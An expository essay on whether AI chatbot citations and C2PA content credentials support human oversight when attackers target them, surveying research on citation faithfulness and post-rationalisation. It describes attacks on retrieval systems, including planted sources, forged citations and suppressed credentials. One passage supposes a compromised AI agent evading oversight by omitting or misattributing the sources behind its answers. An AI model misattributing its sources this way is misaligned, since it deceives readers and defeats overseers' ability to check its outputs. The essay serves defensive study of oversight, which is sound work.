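# Provenance displays as a means of human oversight when attackers target them

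## What provenance displays show and what oversight requires

A provenance display is anything on a screen that indicates where an answer or a media file came from, such as a numbered citation in a chatbot's reply, a source link or an icon on a photograph. AI companies and media platforms usually justify these displays by saying that they let people check. Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models gives the example of a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. The first sentence of the answer says that Spain beat England 2–1 and cites Al Jazeera. The second says that this was Spain's record fourth title and cites UEFA, which organises the tournament. If an app shows these citations as small numbers, the reader can believe the answer because it has numbers beside it, believe it because the sources' names are familiar, or open the pages and check whether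 they support it.

A wrong football score matters little, but the same small citation numbers appear beside answers about drug doses and case law, where someone else may gain money or votes from a reader's mistake. The display may help the reader catch the deception or mainly reassure them, depending on what it contains, what readers do with it, and how the interested party can manipulate it beforehand.

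### Citations and credentials

A citation beside a sentence implies that the cited document supports the sentence. Many readers will also assume that the system got the sentence from that document, which is a separate claim. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, call the first property citation correctness and the second citation faithfulness. A citation can have both properties even when the document itself is wrong.

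A citation may also contain very little information. In Google's format it holds a web address, a page title and two numbers marking where the cited part of the answer begins and ends. It includes no passage from the source, so a reader who wonders about "record fourth" has to find the relevant line on UEFA's page. The interface designer decides how easy that page seems to reach. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared nine chat systems as they stood in July 2025. All nine put references inside the text, six also used a sidebar and five a footer. Eight gave clickable links, seven used icons, and only five used numbers.

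The other kind of provenance display shows signed credentials attached to media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a technical standard that lets a camera, an editing program or an image generator attach a signed record to a file, stating who or what made or edited it. The record is called a content credential, and software that checks it and reports the result is called a validator. In C2PA's example, Alice sends her friend Bob a video containing alarming allegations, and he opens it in an application with a validator. He learns which organisation published the video, that the signature comes from a trusted implementation, and that nobody has modified the video since the signer attached the credential. These checks depend on a digital signature that stops matching if anyone alters the file or the record.

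Bob does not learn whether the allegations are true. If the publisher invented them, every check Bob can run will still pass. C2PA states that credentials involve no judgement about whether the provenance data is true, let alone the video. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), adds that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

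So a credential binds a record firmly to a file, but viewers must still judge the content themselves. A citation directs readers to the source material, but the link between the answer and the cited document is weak because of how AI systems produce citations.

### How an answer gets its citations

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which a language model first fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. In outline:

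1. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries. In Google's version, the model first judges whether a search would improve the answer at all.
2. A retriever, which is a search program, ranks documents from the web or from a private collection and returns the top few.
3. The system places text from those documents in the model's input, next to the question, with a label on each.
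4. The model writes its answer and, as it goes, writes the labels of the documents it credits.
5. Ordinary software finds the labels and turns them into links, numbers or icons.

The fourth step is the weakest. *VeriCite* (2025), which proposes a method for verifying citations, describes a common approach in which the model generates citations as regular tokens, the same units of text that make up the rest of its answer. A citation produced this way can be wrong just as any other part of the answer can.

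Vendors differ in how much of the citation process they enforce in software. OpenAI's *citation formatting* guide has the model write a marker containing a source's identifier, which the developer's software turns into a link. The suggested prompt tells the model never to invent an identifier, but the prompt can't enforce this, and the guide separately advises developers to validate the result before users see it. Anthropic's *Citations* feature handles more of the process in software. It splits documents into sentences, has the model output citations in a fixed format, and converts them into quoted text and a location in the document. Because software extracts the quotation, Anthropic can guarantee that each citation points to a real place in a document the developer supplied. This guarantee is useful but narrow, since it does not cover whether the quoted sentence supports the claim beside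 it. Anthropic also warns developers who extract data fields this way that a field may come back with no citation.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that all four offer citations, but none offers cryptographic provenance for the documents behind them. It describes the citations as "model-generated attributions, not tamper-evident bindings". A validator reports a mismatch if someone edits a photograph signed with a content credential, but a chatbot's citation looks the same after someone rewrites the web page it cites.

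### Four conditions for oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks call for it. The paper judges the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a citation helps only if it is part of an oversight channel, meaning a route by which people learn enough about a system's output to detect a fault and act on it.

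Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four things an overseer must have: the power to make a difference (causal power), adequate knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), control over their own attention and actions (self-control), and the right motives for the role (fitting intentions). Their list describes a person, but it can be adapted into four conditions for a display and the people who use it.

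The display must correctly identify where the text came from. If it attributes the sentence about Spain's fourth title to UEFA's page but the sentence came from somewhere else, even a careful reader of that page is examining the wrong evidence.

Oversight requires someone to look at the display, which takes self-control and motive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reading footnotes to answers that are nearly always right is fairly similar.

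Oversight requires that people can find faults by looking. According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on both how detectable the errors are and how well the overseer can identify them. For example, a patient may open the clinical trial that a chatbot cited and have no way to tell that it tested a different dose.

The finding must lead to action. A lone reader may do no more than decline to rely on the answer, which protects that reader but leaves the wrong answer in place for the next one. Protecting other readers requires someone to report the problem to a person with authority over the system, and that person to respond. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to do something, such as a stop button that does not work. A feedback button is also a pseudo-option if nobody reads the messages sent through it.

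All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the channel would work in only about two cases out of five.

Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight does not arise incidentally and that an organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them time. Nobody has assigned ordinary readers to oversee a chatbot's answers, so a company that counts public-facing citations as a safeguard is relying on people who may not know they have that job. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of human control", where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it. A citation that nobody can usefully check would fit that description.

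### When someone wants the display to fail

The faults described so far have been accidental, and such faults can be common. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Newer systems have since replaced most of the ten. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and had probably never existed. Three newer models brought their rate of confirmed broken links below 1% with a fairly simple remedy, a tool that tests whether links work.

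That remedy works because an invented address leads nowhere, but a deceiver's page loads normally. Figures like these are averages over the faults that happen to occur, and an adversary does not pick faults at random. If a reader catches nine in ten accidental faults, an attacker who discovers the kind that reader misses, and can produce it at will, escapes detection every time. The attacker can also choose the question, perhaps one that thousands of people will ask in the week before an election, and leave every other answer alone so that the system's average stays excellent. The mean detection rate is the right measure for accidental faults, but protection against an adversary depends on the detection rate in the worst case that the adversary can reach.

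*Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, concludes more generally that human oversight is itself a new attack surface and becomes a more attractive target as regulation comes to depend on it. Ansari's survey rates the logging of retrieved documents and citations against twelve combinations of an adversary's role and capability. Of the six combinations that apply, it rates the logging as partial against four and inadequate against two.

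An adversary can defeat a provenance display in three main ways.

Suppression means removing or hiding provenance information so that users do not see it. For example, a seller on a second-hand site might advertise a sofa with a picture from an image generator. The original file carried a credential recording that origin, but the copy in the listing has none, so the buyer sees what looks like an ordinary photograph. Young and colleagues also describe attacks that overload a validation service until it is unavailable, which has much the same effect on someone trying to check a picture.

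Forgery means making a display show a false origin. For example, a picture of a flooded high street might circulate with a credential that names the local newspaper, although none of its photographers took it. Forgery can also make authentic media appear synthetic. Young and colleagues discuss these "reversal" attacks, which would help people discredit genuine footage that embarrasses them.

A planted source is a document written to mislead an AI system, and the system may then cite it accurately. For example, a supplement company might publish what looks like an independent comparison of sleep remedies, with its own product ranked first. A chatbot finds the page, repeats the ranking and cites it. The provenance display is entirely truthful, so a reader who clicks the citation finds the same ranking and becomes more convinced of the error.

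Which of these attacks someone can carry out depends on their access to the system. Someone who only writes web content has the least access, since they can alter only what a retriever might find. They can still forge citations as well as plant sources, without touching the display. *CiteShade* (2026) reports experiments in which an attacker who controlled a single retrieved document could make a model give a chosen wrong answer while the citation beside it named a different, trusted document.

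A distributor of media, such as a person who forwards a clip or a platform that hosts it, can remove the provenance data from a file, as C2PA acknowledges, but cannot rewrite a signed record without breaking the signature. Someone who holds a trusted signing key can sign a false statement, and it will pass validation. The key holder may be a dishonest publisher or a thief who stole an honest publisher's key.

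The operator of an AI system or website decides what reaches the screen. OpenAI requires developers who display its web search results to make citations clearly visible and clickable, which implies that they could do otherwise. In Anthropic's citations feature, the developer supplies both the documents and the titles that come back with each citation. A dishonest operator could therefore drop a source, mislabel it or fill the collection with documents of its own choosing. Because the citations are not digitally signed, an outsider would have few ways to detect this.

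The last possible attacker is the model itself. Ditz and colleagues count among the possible malicious actors a sufficiently powerful AI agent that tries to evade oversight after an attacker has compromised it. Such a model would be well placed to do this in a RAG system because it already writes the citations. It could leave out the document that shaped an answer or credit a more respectable one, and only a check made outside the model would reveal this. However, it could not sign a content credential in a newspaper's name unless someone had given it access to the newspaper's key.

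## Three answers to the question

Despite these attacks, many researchers and companies regard provenance displays as a useful safeguard. Others warn that a display can make people trust things they should not, and so help deceivers. A team at Microsoft proposes showing the public only the most reliable provenance signals and leaving the weaker ones to trained investigators. Few people hold strictly to one of these views, and several of the writers cited below have written things that support more than one.

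### Displays as a working check

Without a source, a reader has to judge a claim by how plausible it sounds, and language models are good at sounding plausible. A link gives the reader something outside the answer that might contradict it, as UEFA's page might in the football example.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives this view its best experimental support. Participants showed less overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong AI answers, when the answers came with sources. Many wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer because a source conflicted with it. The researchers suggest that sources may prompt people to think slowly and analytically instead of deferring to a fluent reply.

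Explanations, meaning the supporting detail that a chatbot writes around its answer, did not have the same benefit. They made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A likely reason for the difference is that the same model writes the answer and the explanation, so it can fluently justify a wrong answer, while a source written by someone else might contradict it.

If sources help people who read them, a display that nobody uses may just be poorly designed. Kim and colleagues suggest putting sources above the explanation, because a good explanation seems to make people less inclined to look at the sources. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) likewise treats transparency as depending on how visible, accessible and easy to take in the sources are, as well as on whether citations exist.

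In a reply to common criticisms, C2PA (2025) presents content credentials for images and video as a way to reduce the threat of misinformation alongside fact-checking, media literacy and forensic detection of fakes, not as a cure-all. Ordinary photo metadata can already hold a date or a location, but no identifiable person or organization vouches for it. A content credential puts the same information in a signed record, so a viewer can attribute it to someone. The record can also list the file's "ingredients", such as the original of an edited photograph or the prompt for a generated image.

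Such a system exposes forgers who alter a signed photograph and carelessly leave the old credential attached. More careful forgers can get round it, but it is still worth having if many forgers are careless. C2PA runs a conformance programme to make validators and signing tools dependable. Companies provide evidence that their products follow the standard, and C2PA publishes a list of those that qualify.

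The main weakness of this case is that its best evidence comes from non-adversarial conditions. Kim and colleagues stress that the sources in their experiment were real and mostly accurate and relevant. They warn that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help, and could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

### Displays as borrowed credibility

The opposite view starts from that warning. If people treat a citation or an icon as a mark of quality without checking what it refers to, an attacker can gain credibility by getting one to appear.

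In an experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), references raised people's trust in AI search results even when the references were invalid or hallucinated. Li and Aral call this effect a "veneer of rigor", and it was stronger among people with less education. They conclude that debates about trust in AI should give interface design as much weight as the reliability of the underlying model, because a company can make people trust its answers more without improving the answers.

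Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, base their explanation on two older ideas. One is social proof, the tendency to accept something because other people appear to endorse it. A citation looks like an endorsement from outside the AI system. The other is from the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that trusting someone means monitoring them less, as when a customer leaves a trusted mechanic to repair a car unwatched. Ding and colleagues infer that being able to check an answer makes people trust it more, whether or not they check it, and that people who do check are showing a lack of trust.

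Ding and colleagues present the gain in trust as useful and do not discuss attackers. But if, as their explanation suggests, a link raises trust even when nobody opens it, an attacker needs only to include one. The readers who trust the answer most will also be the least likely to open the link, so the display would work worst as a check for the readers it had reassured.

An answer can seem grounded in a source even without a link. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, imagine a chatbot that tells a user, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The sentence invokes an authority but gives the user nothing to open. Biswas and Lin distinguish such language from evidence that a user can inspect, and warn that an interface which only signals grounding "may create false reassurance". They also note that an interface that requires constant checking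 burdens its users.

Commercial incentives could make the problem worse. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users favour answers with more references, so a company that tunes its product to please users has a reason to add references whether or not they help anyone check the answers. Layout may also persuade people. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), a sidebar that kept sources always visible increased agreement with the claims under discussion.

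In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) independently analyzed the security of C2PA, a standard for content credentials, and concluded that the specifications do not achieve their claimed security goals. They argue that C2PA may mislead users, platforms and policymakers who rely on it too early, and that its advocates have sometimes overstated what it can do. They think people might then trust false content and dismiss legitimate content. They would not yet use C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

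They still call C2PA "a promising idea" and list specific repairs, such as requiring validators to check whether a signing certificate has been revoked. Better engineering could therefore resolve much of their objection. The problem Li and Aral describe is harder to fix, because even a perfectly secure display can make a false claim more credible if viewers notice the display but ignore what it contains.

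### Records for software and investigators

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young et al.), which Microsoft published in February 2026, recommends that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results and giving forensic investigators access to the weaker signals. This caution about public displays is more striking because Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success.

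They call a result high-confidence when the validator finds either a valid credential attached to the file or an imperceptible watermark (a signal hidden in the picture or sound) that leads to a stored copy of the credential. In both cases, the file must exactly match the one the signer signed.

A fingerprint gives a weaker signal. It is a short code that software computes from a picture's general appearance and compares with a database. Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so a match may be false. An investigator can treat the match as a lead and compare the two pictures, but someone scrolling through a social media feed might well accept it as proof.

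Reversal attacks are a particular concern in the study. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study, gives the example of a genuine photograph of a sporting event where most of the crowd supports the home team. An away supporter wants to claim that the crowd is fake, so someone uses AI to make a tiny edit to one person in the corner. Current methods would then label the picture as AI-generated, which would support the false claim.

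Young and colleagues propose to counter this attack by showing more detail, including a small copy of the original picture and the area that changed. They would show the public fewer results, but with enough information about each one for people to judge whether an edit matters.

Provenance records can also be useful when the public never sees them. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* lists fraud prevention, risk management and digital accountability among their possible uses for organisations. An insurer, for example, could check the photographs submitted with claims and send the doubtful ones to an investigator. The insurer has assigned someone to look and can refuse payment, so it meets two of the conditions for oversight that an ordinary reader often doesn't.

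Limiting the public display has drawbacks. A person who films an atrocity on an ordinary phone may have no credential to attach. Young and colleagues expect that as credentials become common, viewers may grow suspicious of footage without them, and suggest that tools might then also need to report when provenance cannot be established. A selective display may also make its own failures more damaging. Young and colleagues point out that the better an AI detector (software that judges from the content alone whether AI made it) performs, the more people will trust its mistakes. The same reasoning should apply to a credential icon that is nearly always right. Viewers will have good reason to believe a fake if a thief signs it with a stolen key before anyone reports the theft.

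It is less clear how this approach would work for chatbot citations. The Microsoft report focuses on images, audio and video. If a citation is unsigned, somebody has to compare the answer with the source. Biswas and Lin advise platform teams and auditors to measure appeals to authority separately from sources that a user can inspect. Otherwise, a company could improve its transparency score by having its chatbot mention experts more often. They say a valuable next step would be to check whether a cited document supports the claim.

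### Common ground

Everyone who writes about content credentials agrees that provenance does not prove truth. Golaszewski and colleagues, the sharpest critics of C2PA among them, describe its output as "provenance signals, not proof of authenticity", which is close to C2PA's own position. They also widely agree that a poor display can do harm, and Kim and colleagues, Biswas and Lin, and the Microsoft team all call for tests with real users.

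The proposals also overlap. The 2026 report would restrict public displays, but one of its authors, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, also argues for them. Microsoft quotes him as warning that without "accessible, human-centered provenance tools" society may lose the ability to tell fact from fiction. Golaszewski and colleagues want certified products to undergo independent security audits, and they also want services that direct users to the original source of a file.

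The remaining disagreement is mostly about facts: what ordinary people do with a display, what an attacker can do to it, and whether specialists would do any better.

### The disputed questions

1. Did the cited source produce the answer? If citations usually name the document that the model relied on, displays can work as a check. The case for borrowed credibility grows if models often engage in post-rationalisation, which means attaching a supporting source to an answer that they reached by other means. Only software that can trace what the model used would then reveal the real origin.

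2. How often do people open the sources? Frequent opening would support the working-check view, and rare opening would suggest that displays have most of their effect through appearance. The average could mislead, however. If people open few links but choose the answers that are doubtful or important, a small amount of checking might catch many of the errors that matter.

3. Do displays improve judgement or only raise trust? A display that works as a check should help people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. If it raises trust in both by the same amount, it is lending credibility to the wrong answers.

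4. Can an attacker tamper with the sources that an AI answer cites without readers noticing? Displays remain useful against attackers if a careful reader can spot a planted source or a misdirected citation. If even careful readers cannot, the display helps the attacker, and the case for leaving the work to software depends on whether software can spot what they miss.

5. Can signed credentials withstand forgery? C2PA's position looks stronger if the known failures come from faulty products that their makers can repair. Failures in the standard itself would favour its critics. They would also undermine Microsoft's proposal, which depends on having some signals that deserve high confidence.

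6. What do viewers make of missing or conflicting credentials? If they understand a missing credential as "origin unknown", wide public display is fairly safe. If they take it as evidence of fakery, or do not know what to believe when two validators disagree, there is a better case for showing only high-confidence results. But that policy would itself leave more files without a visible credential, so confusion about missing ones would count partly against it.

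7. Can software and auditors do the checking instead? The case for relying on specialists needs tools that still work when attackers adapt to them, and auditors who have access to the system and the power to get faults corrected. If attackers can fool the tools as easily as they fool readers, handing over the work would only change who is deceived.

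## Whether a cited source is the one that produced the answer

A reader can test citation correctness by opening the source and looking for the claim. Citation faithfulness is harder to establish, even without tampering.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those the system retrieved, it must support the claim, and it must have had a causal effect on the claim. A citation is correct if it meets the second requirement, so a correct citation can still be unfaithful.

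Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose the retriever returns one document that states Berlin is the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, so the citation is correct. It is also faithful if the model took the answer from that document. But language models learn the capital of Germany in training, so the model may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then cited the first document because it contained the same answer. That would be post-rationalisation, and the reader would see the same text in either case.

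An experimenter could test whether the model relied on the first document by editing it to say that Bonn is the capital and asking again. A model that relied on the document should change its answer or stop citing the document for it. If the model still answers "Berlin" and cites the edited document, it is attaching the citation for some other reason.

Published figures are easy to misread because researchers use the word "faithful" in several ways. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) applies it to any citation whose source supports the claim, which is correctness. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model cites what a human author would have cited. Correctness is also much easier to measure from outside than faithfulness. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes software that extracts each claim and its citation from a research report, fetches the cited page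 and scores the pair. Rao and colleagues quote a similar test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. They also quote a 2026 test on 100 tasks drawn from real use, where the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These results don't show how many of the correct citations were faithful.

### Testing for post-rationalisation

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from 2024 that the company Cohere trained specifically to give sourced answers. They took real people's questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset and supplied five Wikipedia passages with each. They recorded which passages the model cited for a phrase in its answer. Then they copied the phrase, typically about four tokens long, to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. If the model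 now cited the altered passage for the same phrase, they counted that as post-rationalisation.

A model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, citing two passages. When researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

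The results depended heavily on which passage received the phrase:

| Passage that received the phrase | Usable cases | Model cited it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage, retrieved for another question | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. That is the highest of the three rates, and the rate across all usable cases is 35%. The researchers discarded the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the original phrase did not reappear in the answer. More importantly, every case in the table contains a planted phrase. The 57% is therefore the rate at which the model cited passages that the researchers had doctored in one particular way, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful.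 The paper's conclusion describes the figure more carefully, as a share of the insertions.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether the doctored passage contained enough information to produce the answer, which would make citing it reasonable. When they gave the model only that passage, it reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to just over 40% when they gave it the passages it had originally cited. The difference suggests most of the doctored passages did not really contain the claim. But the second figure is surprisingly low for genuine sources, and the researchers think unstable wording from one run to the next may be part of the reason.

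Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, also from 2024. As a control, they measured how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted phrase. The model had to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so a doctored passage could gain a citation only by displacing another. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the citation moved to the summary.

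This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text. The rate was zero in the control runs. These rates are far below 57%, and the citation format may explain part of the gap. Command-R+ could add the doctored passage to a list, while Qwen could cite it only by dropping the correct source. The rates vary too much for any single one to describe language models in general.

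Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. Two were statistically indistinguishable from it, and the third was slightly worse on the web text. The experiment could probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The result is unsurprising, because the agents earned the same reward for a correct answer whichever passage they cited.

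Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another way to read the planting test. Once a passage contains the words of the answer, a model told to answer only from the passages could be following instructions when it cites that passage. They did not check by hand how often this reading fits. The test also doesn't show that an answer came from memory, because the model may have learned about Ledger's role from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. The test clearly shows that citations can follow matching words, but it is weaker evidence about where the answers came from.

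*Cited but Unused* (2026) addresses that question more directly by replacing the relevant value in every passage that contained it, so a model that still gave the original value must have drawn on memory. Qwen2.5-7B did this for 35 of the 425 claims that the paper could classify, and the 14-billion-parameter version did it for 56 of 280. Most answers therefore followed the documents, but the smaller model put a citation on all 35 of its answers from memory, and the larger one on 50 of its 56. Both models cited claims taken from the passages about as often (96% and 93%), so a reader could tell almost nothing from the presence of a citation about whether the model had used the documents.

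In that experiment, a reader could catch the fault by opening the source, because the cited passage gave a different value from the answer. In ordinary use, the passage will usually match the model's memory of a well-known fact, so the reader will find nothing wrong.

Van Dort and Heuss studied the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model released in 2024. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which pieces made a citation appear or disappear. For a question about the capital of Uganda, an important early signal was that the word "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive parts, although they had expected a faithful citation to depend strongly on it. They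 suggest that the process that determines whether the model cites a document may run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. Their detailed analysis used short factual questions with a single document, so longer answers may work differently.

Three of these papers date from 2026, but all the tests used models released in 2024, except for the three search agents, which are 2025 systems trained from one of those models. The tests therefore don't show how often the leading systems of late 2026 post-rationalise. Newer models may cite more carefully, but they also hold more facts in memory, which gives them more opportunities to answer without the documents. The planting test requires only control over the passages, so outside researchers could run it on many commercial models.

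### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

The models in these tests produced citations as part of their answers. A system can instead write the whole answer and add citations in a second pass. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for nearly all the methods.

They measured coverage, the proportion of the expected citations that appear in the response, and a score for correctness. The correctness score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's citations that are right) and recall (the share of the right citations that the model finds). It is therefore stricter than asking whether each cited page supports its claim. The most elaborate method of each kind gave these results:

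| Dataset | While writing: correctness | While writing: coverage | Afterwards: correctness | Afterwards: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 94% | 27% | 77% | 74% |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets and clearly lower correctness only on FEVER. (The paper's text gives this lower score as 75%, but its detailed results give 77%.) Much of the apparent choice on FEVER between a few excellent citations and many fairly good ones comes from the particular methods used. The trade-off was much smaller with a simpler retrieval method, where citing while writing scored 77% for correctness at 70% coverage and citing afterwards scored 67% at 75%.

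The paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same words, yet it reports 88% recall and 27% coverage for the same method on FEVER. These numbers are probably more reliable for comparing methods than for estimating what a reader would find.

Two library staff experienced in checking citations also examined samples of the output. They judged that the sources supported every claim in 78% of responses with citations added after writing, and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. They flagged citations that were invented or outside the reference collection in 37% and 41% of responses, respectively. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after writing as the default for high-stakes uses, and citing during writing where precision matters most.

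None of these measures tests faithfulness, and the recommendation looks worse on that criterion. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added afterwards as unfaithful by design. A document that the system finds only after writing the answer cannot have influenced it. If the second pass uses documents that the model had already read, one of them may well have influenced the answer, but the second pass only looks for a match. A citation added during writing can reflect what the model used, though the planting tests show that it often may not. So a company that follows the recommendation may give its users more claims they can check but less information about where the answers came from.

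### The effect of author labels

A model's choice of citation can also depend on information unrelated to whether a passage contains the answer. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of telling a model who wrote each passage. The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 500 questions from each of two datasets. Only one of the passages retrieved for each question contained the answer. They labelled the passages as written by a human or by a language model, then swapped the labels.

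Abolghasemi and colleagues report that authorship labels shifted language models' citation quality by 3% to 18%. The models cited more accurately when the passage with the answer was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written. Differences in writing style might have caused this, so the researchers repeated the test using the same human-written passages and changing only the labels. On one dataset, Llama 3's citation precision was 57.4% when the passage with the answer had the human label and 45.7% when the others had it. GPT-4's precision was 69.1% and 65.8%, respectively.

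The answers changed much less than the citations. Llama 3 scored 80.8% for answer correctness with the favourable labels and 78.4% with the unfavourable ones, and GPT-4 scored 78.4% and 79.4%. This difference would be hard to explain if the citations simply recorded which passage the model had used, but it fits van Dort and Heuss's suggestion that citing is partly separate from answering.

In this experiment, only one passage contained the answer, and the instructions told the models to cite only relevant documents. Preferring a human-written source might be reasonable if two sources said the same thing. The three models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. The more lasting concern is that whoever publishes a document usually writes its author label too, which could help someone trying to attract citations.

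### Measuring influence by removing a source

A more direct way to find out whether a source influenced an answer is to take it away. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, describe the standard version of this removal test, called leave-one-out attribution. It keeps the wording of the answer fixed and compares the probability that the model gives to that answer with and without the source:

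influence of a source = log p(answer given all sources) − log p(answer given all sources but that one)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the town library closes on Fridays, and it answers "6 pm". It has three sources: the library's website, which gives 6 pm, a history of the building, and an old leaflet that gives 5 pm. With all three sources, the model assigns the answer a probability of 0.80. These invented numbers show what happens when each source is removed, using natural logarithms:

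| Source removed | Probability of "6 pm" | Influence of that source |
|---|---|---|
| Library website | 0.05 | log 0.80 − log 0.05 = 2.77 |
| History of the building | 0.80 | log 0.80 − log 0.80 = 0 |
| Old leaflet | 0.90 | log 0.80 − log 0.90 = −0.12 |

The website made the answer 16 times as likely, the history had no effect, and the leaflet made it slightly less likely. Citing the website would therefore be faithful, while citing the history would be neither faithful nor correct.

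The test requires running the model once for each source and once more with all of them. This takes a lot of compute when the sources are long, although Liu and colleagues approximated the results more than 300 times faster, partly by using a smaller model from the same family.

A more basic problem appears when two sources state the same fact. Suppose the retriever also finds a local newspaper's listing that gives 6 pm, and the probability of the answer rises to 0.82. If the experimenter removes the website, the probability falls only to 0.80, because the newspaper still supplies the closing time. The website's influence is now log 0.82 − log 0.80, or about 0.02, and the newspaper's is the same for the same reason. Removing both would reduce the probability to 0.05, so their joint influence is 2.80. Removing one source at a time therefore gives each a score near zero, although together they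 account for nearly all of the model's confidence in the answer.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. A good retriever may make it harder to tell which source produced the answer, because it finds several pages that answer the question.

The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It averages how much each source adds across every order in which the sources could be added. If the other two documents stay in place, the website adds 2.77 when it comes before the newspaper and 0.02 when it comes after, for an average of about 1.40. The newspaper also gets 1.40, and the two shares add up to the joint influence of 2.80. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses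 a similar case in which three AI agents all give the same perfect answer. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so the removal test gives each no credit, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally.

The exact calculation must include every combination of sources. Five sources have 32 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so researchers usually estimate the value from a sample. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared the two approaches for choosing which passages to keep, and found simple removal less accurate but reasonable when computing power is limited.

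Shapley values do not solve the problem of memory, however. If the model learned the library's closing time in training, its memory acts like another copy of the fact, which nobody can remove. Removing both the website and the newspaper might then lower the probability only from 0.82 to 0.75, a joint influence of 0.09. That would leave very little credit to divide between the two pages, however much the model had drawn on them.

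Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this problem directly. They further trained Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models from 2025 on one collection of cybersecurity documents, then asked them questions with three passages from that collection and three from another held out of this training. They adapted four influence measures, including leave-one-out and Shapley-style methods, to sort the passages into the two groups. The best result was 52% correct, and guessing would get 50%. The measures were not designed for this task, so the result shows a limit on what their scores can reveal but does not make them useless.

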